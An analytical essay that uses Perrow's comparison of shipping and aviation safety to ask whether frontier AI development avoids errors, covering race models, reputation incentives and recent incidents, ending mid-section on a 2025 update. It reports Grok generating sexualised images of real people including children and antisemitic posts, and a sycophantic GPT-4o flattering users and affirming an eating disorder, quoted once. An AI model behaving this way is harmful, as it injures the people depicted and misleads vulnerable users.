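# The case that frontier AI is already an error-avoiding industry

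## What makes an industry avoid errors or produce them

Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist who studied how organisations cause accidents, wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999) after the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. The book is best known for arguing that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, but it also compares whole industries. Safety reforms came faster to airlines than to ships, and Perrow traced the difference to who suffered when the equipment failed and who had the power to demand repairs. He called shipping an error-inducing system, meaning an industry whose structure of ownership, incentives and oversight produces errors and defeats attempts to reduce them. In an error-avoiding system, of which air transport is the standard example, the structure gives those in charge both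 reason and means to find, report and correct errors.

Frontier AI is the development of AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It arguably already resembles the airline industry, because a few companies with reputations to lose make the products, many people see the products fail, engineers can often fix faults quickly, and outsiders test the models. Launches under time pressure, weakened safety promises and the incidents of 2026 are evidence against this view. The comparison of ships with aircraft provides a standard for weighing the two sides.

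Few companies develop frontier AI. The American ones include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are among the leading Chinese developers. Several of the Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot recall a faulty one. The American companies mostly keep their strongest models on computers they control and sell access, so they can change or withdraw a model after release. They also use models inside the company before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, which is called internal deployment.

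### Two kinds of accident

Perrow's theory starts from two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly see. An assembly line has little of it, because a breakdown in the middle has predictable effects at the far end. A chemical plant has more, because engineers use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can surface far from its origin. Perrow gives the example of a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a badly charted wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to lie where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The damage had created a path from the bottom of the hull to the engine room that nobody had designed and that the crew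 had no way of knowing about.

Tight coupling, the second property, is a lack of slack. Processes run fast and in a fixed order, there is one way to get the result, and the only buffers are the ones the designers planned. A system can be tightly coupled but simple, like a dam, or complex but loosely coupled, like a university, where someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision.

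Where both properties are high, Perrow expected system accidents, in which several failures interact in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. His model was Three Mile Island. *Accidents, Normal* (2001), his encyclopedia article, lists four failures there. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators followed their training, which made matters worse. More than half the core melted, and all of it might have if someone who arrived about two hours in had not seen what was happening.

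System accidents are rare. Component failure accidents, which come from a failure that people could have foreseen and prevented, are far more common. Perrow put most of the famous disasters of the 1980s in this class, including the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In each, he wrote, designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes. If most accidents are preventable, an industry's record depends heavily on whether anyone has a reason to prevent them. Tolerating many small failures also makes system accidents more likely, because the failures have more chances to combine.

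Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and that its definitions are too loose to tell which ones. He adds that later versions, which bring in interest groups and power, replace the theory instead of expanding it. That last objection matters little here, because interests and power are the part needed to compare industries.

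Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's account of complexity but think he was too pessimistic about remedies. They argue that the only engineering remedy he considered was backup parts, and that he was right that these make a system more complex. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But designers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling between parts of a system. In their view, air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. Perrow had said much the same about air traffic control, so the disagreement is mostly about how many other systems could be made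 safe in the same way.

Perrow puts marine transport and airways in the same cell of his chart of industries, as tightly coupled and more linear than complex. (He puts aircraft, taken as machines, in the complex cell.) Complexity and coupling therefore cannot explain much of the gap between the two industries, which has to come from how people organised them.

### Shipping and the Torrey Canyon

In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* was carrying about 100,000 tons of oil to British Petroleum's deep-water terminal at Angle Bay in Wales. The company's agent had warned the captain that if he missed high water he would have to wait five days for another suitable tide. At sea the ship carried extra oil in its middle tanks to reduce drag, and drew 52 feet 4 inches at its deepest point, slightly too much for the harbour even at high tide. The captain therefore needed to arrive four hours early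 to pump oil towards the bow and stern in calm water, which would reduce the draught by two inches. The captain, whom Perrow describes as experienced and meticulous, chose to save about six hours by passing through the Scilly Islands instead of going round them.

The standard pilot book called the passage "perfectly simple" in good weather, provided the navigator checked the ship's position often. But fishing boats kept the captain from making his final turn where he wanted to. He was running at full speed in the channel, and six minutes later another bearing showed that he had overshot. He ordered the wheel hard to the left, but nothing happened because he had left the steering on automatic. He switched it to manual and helped the helmsman turn the wheel, but it was too late. The ship struck the rocks, and its oil spread along the coasts of the English Channel.

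"If only" statements about this accident are easy to collect, and Perrow lists several: if the fishing boats had stayed in port, if the captain had slowed down when he saw them, if he had remembered the switch. He also admits that nobody knows why the captain did some of what he did, or whether to believe his explanations. The economic pressure is clearer. In open water, with hours to spare, a captain who forgets a switch loses only a few moments. By the time this ship reached the islands, the tide and the agent's warning had left no spare time, so small mistakes could become serious. Perrow calls this production pressure, meaning pressure to deliver sooner or more cheaply that reduces the time and attention people give to safety.

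An industry becomes error-inducing through conditions that reach beyond any one hurried captain. The National Academies' *A Human Systems Perspective on Marine Navigation and Piloting* lists those that Perrow identified in shipping: economic pressure on captains in general, an authoritarian order on board that suits interdependent work badly, the structure of the industry and of its insurance, and the difficulty of regulating ships nationally or internationally. On the traditional bridge, as the study describes it, custom treats the captain's decisions as correct and communication runs downwards. An order to change engine speed may pass through three people on the bridge before it reaches the engineer, and each of them can mishear it. A junior officer who notices a mistake has no established way to say so unless the company and the captain have deliberately created one. The study suggests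 that this might be an important weakness, though it examined no empirical research on it.

Who gets hurt also matters. *Why Ships Keep Crashing*, a discussion on the mariners' forum gCaptain, summarises Perrow on this point. The identifiable victims of marine accidents are low-status sailors with weak unions or none, and elites do not sail on Liberian tankers. The victims of oil and chemical spills are anonymous and scattered, and the harm reaches them late. Neither group can easily put pressure on shipowners.

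The best evidence that this affects safety comes from Leo Tasca, a graduate student of Perrow's, who examined four cases in which ships hit stationary objects and caused very large damage. In each case, the Coast Guard and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, published a finding of probable cause, and the injured parties sued. Tasca compared the findings with the court records and found that the investigators had every time neglected or ignored the factors that would have made the owners liable. The claimants won all four suits. Perrow had used one of the official reports in his book, and he wrote of his dismay in the 1999 afterword. Four cases are few, and cases that reach trial may be unusual, but all four showed the same pattern and the courts had tested the evidence.

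Perrow suspected that the bias came from the investigators' surroundings. Shipping had weak unions, fragmented customers and a weakened Coast Guard, so nobody with power was watching. He expected less bias in the aviation wing of the same agency, the NTSB, because the interests around it were stronger. If he was right, an independent investigator also needs somebody outside it who is ready to object when it goes easy on an owner.

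Shipping has changed since Perrow wrote. Shaw, in *What's Behind Human Error?*, describes the International Safety Management Code of the 1990s, which made shipowners set up audited safety systems and appoint someone ashore to take up the crew's concerns. Tanker incidents fell from 1990 until about 2003. Shaw, a marine engineer, credits the procedures but doubts that more of them will help, because paperwork now adds to the load on tired crews. Owners still pay heavily for time in port, and some crews earn bonuses for keeping the ship running. A bonus for fewer injuries can simply reduce how many are reported. So an industry can improve under outside pressure while many of the old incentives remain, and one that is "error-inducing" now may not stay that way.

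### Air transport and the reporting of mistakes

The gCaptain discussion also gives Perrow's list of what made air travel different. Pilots had a strong union. Members of Congress flew. Anyone could identify the victims of a crash and the company responsible, and the victims' families had easy access to the courts. Demand was elastic, meaning that frightened passengers could decline to fly and airlines would lose money at once. These pressures work on airline owners even if they are no more ethical than shipowners.

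The American government also has one agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), write and enforce the rules, and another, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigate accidents, so the investigators have no rules of their own to defend. Perrow still criticized the FAA and did not give it the main credit for safety.

Courts and investigators act after a crash, while the Aviation Safety Reporting System deals with the far larger number of mistakes that do no damage. It grew out of a 1974 crash in which a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misread a confusing chart and the instructions of air traffic control. Investigators learned that United pilots already knew about the hazard because United ran an internal programme for reporting near misses. TWA had no such programme, and nobody had passed the warning on. The FAA had tried a national scheme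 in the late 1960s that was officially free of punishment, but it failed because pilots and controllers had little reason to confess to the body that could discipline them.

The second attempt, in 1975, used intermediaries. NASA supervised the system and hired a research institute, Battelle, to run it. Pilots received immunity except in extreme cases. Staff removed identifying details from each report before making it public. Perrow found the reports strikingly frank and used them in his own research. When he wrote, the system received more than 4,000 a year. By the time of Clearfield and Tilcsik's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018), it was receiving thousands a month.

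Clearfield and Tilcsik describe a crew that received a late runway change, which required a very steep descent, and could not reach the assigned altitude in time. The crew filed a report, and the FAA changed the approach procedure so that later crews would not face the same descent. No one had been hurt, and in many industries no one beyond the people involved would have heard of such an incident. Perrow thought that nuclear power and shipping would benefit greatly from a similar reporting system.

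Airlines once had the same trouble with authority as the shipping industry. First officers often failed to question a captain's bad decision. From the late 1970s, a training programme called Crew Resource Management made speaking up a duty. It taught crews set phrases for raising a concern and proposing a solution, and it taught captains to listen. The shipping industry later adopted the idea as "bridge team" training.

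Clearfield and Tilcsik reported that no one had died in an American commercial airline accident since 2013, even though the system had become much more complex since the 1960s. They credit this record more to the industry's readiness to learn than to strict oversight. That seems only half right, because government agencies arranged the immunity for pilots, and airlines wanted to learn partly because of passengers and lawyers.

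The safety record also belongs to only one part of aviation, and where the pressures weaken, flying starts to look more like shipping. In the 1999 afterword Perrow noted that Africa's accident rate was 26 times that of the United States, and that in 1996 about 16 per cent of the world's carriers had 70 per cent of the accidents. He had come to think that American air traffic controllers judged themselves mainly by how many aircraft they fitted into the landing slots, and treated safety as a limit they had to respect. A contributor to the gCaptain thread compares small cargo aircraft with neglected tugs, saying that pilots fly machines that badly need repair when no passengers are aboard to complain. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, originated with a manufacturer at the centre of the industry.

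Perrow called shipping "error-inducing", but he may not have called air travel "error-avoiding" in 1984. A gCaptain contributor who quotes from the aviation chapter gives the term as "error reducing", which means nearly the same thing.

### Why preventable accidents persist

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow gave three reasons why component failure accidents keep happening even where they could cause a catastrophe.

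The first factor is production pressure, which multiplies the small failures that lead to accidents of both kinds, though it plays no part in the purest system accident, where designers, managers and operators have all done their jobs properly. Perrow pointed to petrochemical plants, where accidents rose as companies handed maintenance to outside contractors. The contractors' workers did the most dangerous jobs with less experience, less training and lower pay. Their deaths did not appear in the industry's own safety statistics, so the companies could report low figures for their employees. Stated priorities are a poor guide to this pressure. Dulac and colleagues recall that before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, NASA gave its shuttle staff a screensaver counting down to a space station deadline, while its managers maintained that safety came first.

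His second reason is that investigators have interests, and they tend to blame operators, including airline pilots and ships' officers. If an operator is at fault, the owner need only replace or retrain them, whereas a fault in the design or management may require an overhaul. At Three Mile Island, operators were officially blamed for cutting back the emergency water supply, though they had been trained to do this. Perrow added that investigators who find conditions A and B at an accident site usually name them as the cause. Nobody inspects the plants that had A and B but no accident, so a third condition, C, can go unnoticed. Hindsight also distorts inspections. American safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it released toxic gas. Afterwards they returned, called it an accident waiting to happen and fined the company.

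The third reason, which Perrow put forward more tentatively, is that companies can shift risk to the public. His example is Swiss Re, which insures other insurers and found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by judging property risks well. It hired more traders, cut its inspectors and encouraged those who remained to accept risky properties, since every new policy brought in more premiums to trade. Losses rose, but trading profits covered them, while the public bore the additional fires and explosions. Insurers had once pushed factories towards safe practice to avoid paying claims. That motive had faded in this case, though nobody had decided that safety mattered less.

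### The conditions as questions for frontier AI

Some of the conditions that separate shipping from air transport are better supported than others. The evidence is strongest for shared information on errors, because one can trace how a pilot's report leads to a changed procedure. The evidence that unions, courts and critics matter comes from comparing the two industries and from Tasca's four cases. Perrow also believed that elites take more care over hazards they face themselves. This is plausible, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the other differences between airliners and tankers.

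Experience at the operating scale matters because a design that is safe when small may not be safe when scaled up. American utilities took a reactor that the navy had built for submarines and, in Perrow's judgement, scaled it up to an unsafe level to save money. Good management cannot fully make up for this kind of ignorance. A rival school of researchers, who study "high reliability organisations", found that aircraft carriers and air traffic control had excellent safety records, which they credited to training, learning and shared goals. Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations understood their technology almost completely and had safety as a main purpose. The space shuttle, by contrast, had more than 4,000 components in the most critical classes, and at any time it was flying with over 3,000 waivers for problems that engineers had not fully resolved.

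Two further conditions are closer to inferences from Perrow's cases. Accidents cluster in certain phases, such as landing an aircraft or starting up and overhauling a chemical plant. Airline crews land constantly, while plant operators may go a long time between start-ups, so industries differ greatly in how much practice people get in the dangerous phase. An organisation also needs some control over its members, as the petrochemical contractors show. But more obedience is not always safer, as on the traditional ship's bridge, where there was plenty of it. Perrow saw a dilemma here, because tight coupling calls for fast orders from the top and complexity calls for judgement by the people closest to the fault. He knew of no organisation that had fully managed both.

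The conditions give eight questions when we add production pressure and independent investigation from his three reasons and put the shifting of risk alongside the exposure of elites.

| Condition | Ships, aircraft and other cases | Question for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with the operating scale | Utilities scaled up a small naval reactor | Have developers run systems this capable for long enough to know how they fail? |
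| Experience with critical phases | Airline crews land constantly; chemical plants start up less often | How much practice do developers have in releasing a model safely and in stopping a faulty one? |
| Shared information on errors | Pilots report near misses with immunity, and anyone can read the reports | Does a fault that one company finds reach the others and the public, and can staff report it without punishment? |
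| Closeness of elites to the hazard | Legislators fly but do not sail on tankers; coastal residents bear the cost of spills | Do the people who decide on a release share the harm if it goes wrong, and can those who bear it refuse the risk? |
| Control over members | Untrained contractors do dangerous work; junior officers stay silent | Do staff, contractors and the company's own AI systems follow its safety rules, and can a junior employee stop a mistake? |
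| A dense environment of regulators, unions and critics | Airlines face strong unions and lawsuits; shipowners face less resistance | Who outside the company can force it to correct a fault? |
| Independent investigation | The NTSB went easier on shipowners than the courts did | Who decides what caused an incident, and what would an unwelcome answer cost them? |
| Production pressure | A missed tide would have cost the *Torrey Canyon* five days | What does a developer lose by delaying a release, and who has the authority to accept that loss? |

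## A few companies with a reputation to lose

Airlines took care partly because frightened passengers could stay at home and victims' families knew whom to sue. Frontier AI companies look similarly exposed. There are perhaps a dozen of them, and most sell under their own names. When ChatGPT or Claude gives a ridiculous answer, the user knows who made it, can post a screenshot and can try a rival the same day. Large firms buy access for thousands of employees and can switch to a competitor when the contract ends. The researchers who build the models are scarce, and an employer that looks reckless may lose them. The companies also want public contracts, power for data centres and light regulation from governments, and a scandal makes all of these harder to get.

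In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect companies to keep AI under human control mainly because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth buying. Their best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse results. Regulators revoked its licence, and it was about to shut down when the essay appeared. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of the difference in commercial success, though they leave Tesla's case open.

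Four companies are a small sample, and a regulator imposed much of the punishment in Cruise's case. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not mind this objection, because they want regulation to fill the gaps that markets leave. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI regulation, describes the stronger view that competition makes government intervention unnecessary or even counterproductive. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries that raced to the bottom on safety, including steamboats, mines, meatpacking and, in the early twentieth century, aviation. Companies in these industries could push the cost of accidents onto other people, and buyers could not judge how safe a product was. The races stopped once regulation made the companies bear that cost, so air transport did not start out as an error-avoiding system.

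Anthropic hopes that care will also spread between companies through a "race to the top", in which one company's better safeguards give its competitors reason to improve theirs. Its main attempt at this was the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy is a safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and for responding when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies built filters against bioweapon requests much like its own. It is hard to know how much of this was imitation, since the British government was asking the same companies for their safety policies that autumn. Anthropic also said it could maintain its current safeguards alone, but doubted that one company could manage the much stronger ones that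 later models might need.

Even *Don't rely on a race to the top*, which criticizes the idea, grants that competition works on some faults. When unreliable models upset customers, a chief executive promises fixes over the weekend, and once one company has solved the problem, its rivals have to follow. But this depends on customers noticing the fault. They can see false answers for themselves, but they have no similar way to find out how well a company protects its models from theft, or how carefully it tested whether they would help with weapons.

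### When caution pays

Suppose a company could launch a model today or spend two more weeks testing it. If money is all that matters, caution pays when:

**added chance of failure × chance that people trace it to the company × loss if they do > gain from launching earlier**

The figures below are illustrative. The first column describes a visible product fault, such as a chatbot that insults its users. The second describes a rare catastrophe that mostly harms people outside the company.

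| | Visible fault | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure added by launching early | 20% | 0.01% |
| Chance that people trace it to the company | 95% | 50% |
| Company's loss if they do | $500 million | $500 billion (all it is worth) |
| Company's expected loss | $95 million | $25 million |
| Gain from launching early | $40 million | $40 million |
| Harm to everyone | about the same as the company's loss | $1 trillion |

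In the first case, the company should wait. In the second, it launches even though the expected harm to everyone is $100 million, two and a half times what it gains, because it might escape blame and cannot lose more than it is worth. If the catastrophe did ten times as much damage, the company's own expected gain and loss would not change. If it were certain to be blamed, its expected loss would rise to $50 million, just enough to make it wait.

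The gain from launching early matters as much as the loss. If beating a rival to market were worth $100 million, the company would launch early even in the first case.

No manager knows that a risk is one in ten thousand, and most people who run these companies presumably do not want to cause a disaster, whatever it would cost them. The calculation leaves out such motives and is only meant to show where reputation gives companies a strong incentive to avoid harm and where it gives them almost none. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) thinks that AI developers are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harms their systems cause. He cites this and the pressure to outpace competitors as reasons for governments to step in.

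Some harms are easier to trace to a company than others. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media. After a crash, people can usually tell whether the vehicle was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms do, so it is harder to blame any one company. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A false answer on the user's screen is easy to trace, but a phishing email is much harder because the victim sees only the message and may never learn whether a model wrote it, let alone which company's model.

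They also name exceptions that look much like the second column. A company might be so large that its failure does enormous damage before it suffers in the market. Or a small, inconspicuous user of AI might lose control of a system, and the maker's reputation would then be little protection.

### How competition changes the sum

The gain from launching early depends on what rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

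A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The value of µ determines how much skill matters. Cutting corners gains a team little when µ is high but can decide the race when it is low.

Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick. Take the case where nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the cost balance when

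*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With twice as many teams, each takes half the precautions, unless µ is high enough to keep them at complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones take more care. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader with a comfortable margin can afford to be careful, while one that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Setting µ to 2 and *e* to 1 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

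| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually means more danger, and so does more knowledge. But extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability, skill matters a lot, and enmity is moderate. With µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five. It falls because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to come first out of five.

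This is good news for an industry of few companies, and newer work supports the same conclusion. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI (2026)* cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. But AI companies know a good deal about one another, because they publish test scores for most new models and outsiders compare them. That puts them closest to the bottom row of the table, where safety depends on the size of the lead. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 and enmity is at its maximum, the leader's AI has a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

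The model also weakens the reputation argument. Its teams cannot shift the harm from a disaster onto others or escape the blame. They still cut corners, even though a disaster is the worst outcome for them, because losing the race is bad too. Having a lot to lose from its own failures is therefore not enough to make a company careful if it would also suffer badly from a rival's success.

This may apply only partly to real companies. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner, in which only the winner's precautions matter. Their model leaves out customers, regulators and the chance to learn from small failures. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, whereas real customers pay for reliability. Real companies release a new AI model every few months and can make money in second place. These differences probably make the actual race less desperate than the modeled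 one, at least until some company expects a lead that the others could never close.

Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings (2020)*, teams choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds, and a team that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing. This is the reputation argument with the largest possible commercial penalty. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two companies that face a shared risk of disaster. The companies race for ever if the risk is low but not if it is high, which is somewhat reassuring. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for the companies to hold back, while Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance made the race safer. Both findings could be right, because a team that does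 not know where it stands has less reason to gamble, but companies that are trying to go slowly together need to see that nobody is cheating.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)*, human participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Players in a game have no brand to protect, so the result does not transfer directly to companies. But a company that is behind often has less of a reputation to lose, so the companies with the strongest motive to cut corners may also be the least deterred by the risk to their reputation.

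### What visible failures have cost

In February 2023 Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with a sample answer that credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken one in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 8 per cent that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. The mistake had hurt nobody, and the public could not yet use Bard.

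AI companies would be very careful if every failure cost this much. But Google's shares were back at their old price by early April, and it is not clear that investors sold them because of the error. The day before the shares fell, Microsoft had demonstrated a chatbot for its Bing search engine, and many people thought Google had fallen behind. Microsoft's demonstration also contained mistakes, including wrong figures from a company's financial report, but its shares did not fall nearly as much. A Google manager could reasonably have concluded that the company needed to hurry. Google opened Bard to the public six weeks after the error.

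xAI's chatbot, Grok, failed much more seriously on 8 July 2025, when it posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X after a faulty update. Everyone knew whose product it was. Six days later the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic and Google. Officials must have started work on the contract before the posts appeared, so it was hardly a reward for them. Still, the failure did not stop it. Another part of the government did react. *Wired* reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, dropped Grok from a planned offering because of the posts. It signed an agreement with xAI in September, so that penalty lasted about two months.

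Political goodwill can also depend on things other than safety. In 2026 the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after a dispute in which the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute) calls the designation a concerning example of government control over AI. Neither case gives other companies reason to expect that caution will win favour in Washington.

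The most harmful of these episodes began in late 2025, when X users found that Grok would alter photographs of real people on request, including by undressing them. Many of the victims were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. It also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok ended that year with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. X had sent the European Commission three annual reports on its service's risks, but none assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

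The reaction was quick at first. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and X said that it had restricted the editing of pictures. Ofcom welcomed the change but carried on, as the law firm CMS recounts. After that the pressure produced much less:

- In February Ofcom said that the law did not let it investigate xAI itself, MLex reported. It could ask whether X had dealt with the risk of such images spreading, but its power over chatbots that create them was limited.
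- In June, months after xAI had promised to improve, IBTimes UK reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.
- In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. The same month xAI's grade fell from D to F in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which is meant to create reputational pressure.
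- In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation, as Digital Policy Alert records, and left it open. In early December the European Commission had still not reached a decision either.

The penalty was therefore not proportional to the harm. A wrong fact about a telescope was followed by a loss of $100 billion, at least on paper, while the abuse of thousands of people had led to no ruling from either regulator after almost a year. This is partly because xAI was private when the scandal broke and had no share price to fall. Most of the victims were also not customers. People who receive false answers can cancel their subscriptions, but the people who asked Grok to undress someone got what they wanted, and the person in the photograph had no subscription to cancel. That person is more like someone living on a coast where a tanker has run aground than like an airline passenger.

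Vergnolle cites a report in *Le Monde* that French prosecutors suspect Elon Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. If the suspicion is correct, the "loss" in the formula would have been a gain.

xAI may be the exception to the reputation argument. Vergnolle quotes a legal complaint that Grok lacked "industry-standard guardrails", which implies that other companies already had them, before the EU's ban on "nudification" tools took effect in December 2026. Reputation may well have been part of the reason. But one company without such guardrails was enough to cause the harm. Lawsuits could still make failures expensive for xAI, and for OpenAI, which California sued in November 2026, but they come long after a company has decided to launch.

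### Companies that give their models away

Developers of open-weight models have less to lose from many failures. Once a company has published a model, anyone can retrain it, remove its safeguards and run it under a different name, and the developer usually cannot see what people do with it. A victim who traces the harm will probably find whoever ran the model, and they will get most of the blame. Users may also have no subscription to cancel. In the formula, both the chance of tracing and the loss are smaller.

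Developers of open-weight models still have some reason to fix ordinary errors, because businesses that build on these models compare them and can drop an unreliable one. They have much less reason to worry about deliberate misuse, since the people who misuse a model won't complain about it.

This matters more because Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open-weight models are at most a few months behind the most capable closed models. They use this to argue that governments should strengthen defences, such as hospital computer security and the screening of synthetic DNA orders, instead of trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach. The short gap also limits how much protection a company's concern for its reputation can provide. If a well-known company refuses to release something because a scandal would ruin it, a company with less to lose may publish something similar within the year.

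## Finding faults in public use and reversing them

A carmaker that discovers bad brakes has to trace the owners and persuade each of them to visit a garage, whereas OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everybody within hours without users having to do anything. This may be the best support for the view that frontier AI avoids errors, because the company doesn't have to foresee every fault as long as it notices faults early and is willing to undo them.

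### The repair cycle

Before a full release, a developer tests the new version on stored questions, then gives it to a small share of users while the rest keep the old one. Engineers compare the two groups by how often people click "thumbs up" and which of two answers they prefer. If the results are good, the company extends the new version to everyone over some hours or days.

Faults that survive this show up in usage figures, user reports, and screenshots on social media. Engineers then have to work out which of several recent changes caused them. The fastest remedy is usually to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The company can also add a filter that blocks certain requests or answers. Neither fix changes the model itself. A rollback, which replaces a faulty model or setting with an earlier version, is more thorough but takes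 longer, and it only helps if the earlier version was sound. Finally, the company may publish an account of what went wrong.

Developers go through the critical phases often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. Frontier AI developers therefore look much more like airlines than chemical plants in how much practice they get at these phases.

### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

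OpenAI releases models in order to learn from them, a policy it calls iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that developers should release weaker systems first, so that they face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right" when AI is more powerful. Developers would learn what to fix from small public failures while the stakes were still low.

This assumes that public use exposes faults that tests miss, which is clearly true of rare ones. Suppose a model does something harmful once in ten million messages. A test of a million messages would have about a 10 per cent chance of triggering it. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so they would meet the fault about 250 times a day. Public use also reveals faults that nobody thought to test for. In 2022 OpenAI reported that misuse of its early models often differed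 from what it had feared most. It had worried a good deal about disinformation, and found people using the models to advertise dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies.

The other assumption is that what developers learn from one model still applies to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AGI, meaning AI generally smarter than humans, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers would learn little from practising on weak models, and it made sense to treat those models more cautiously than seemed necessary. OpenAI says this is why it held back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

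Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, disputes this history. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, "with lessons shared at each step", and that none of this caution depended on expecting a sudden jump. He worries that the revised history puts the burden of proof on anyone who urges caution, so that a company would ignore concerns unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger.

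He seems to be right that GPT-2 was already an example of iterative deployment. The policy does not specify how large each step should be or how much doubt should stop a release. OpenAI also accepted in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and dangers of releasing models could shift, and said it would change its plans significantly if that happened. It did not say what evidence would show such a shift.

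### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's main model since May 2024. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update, which it did not announce because it expected the effect to be subtle. The new version was sycophantic, a word Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. It flattered people and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits this example to Bloomberg.

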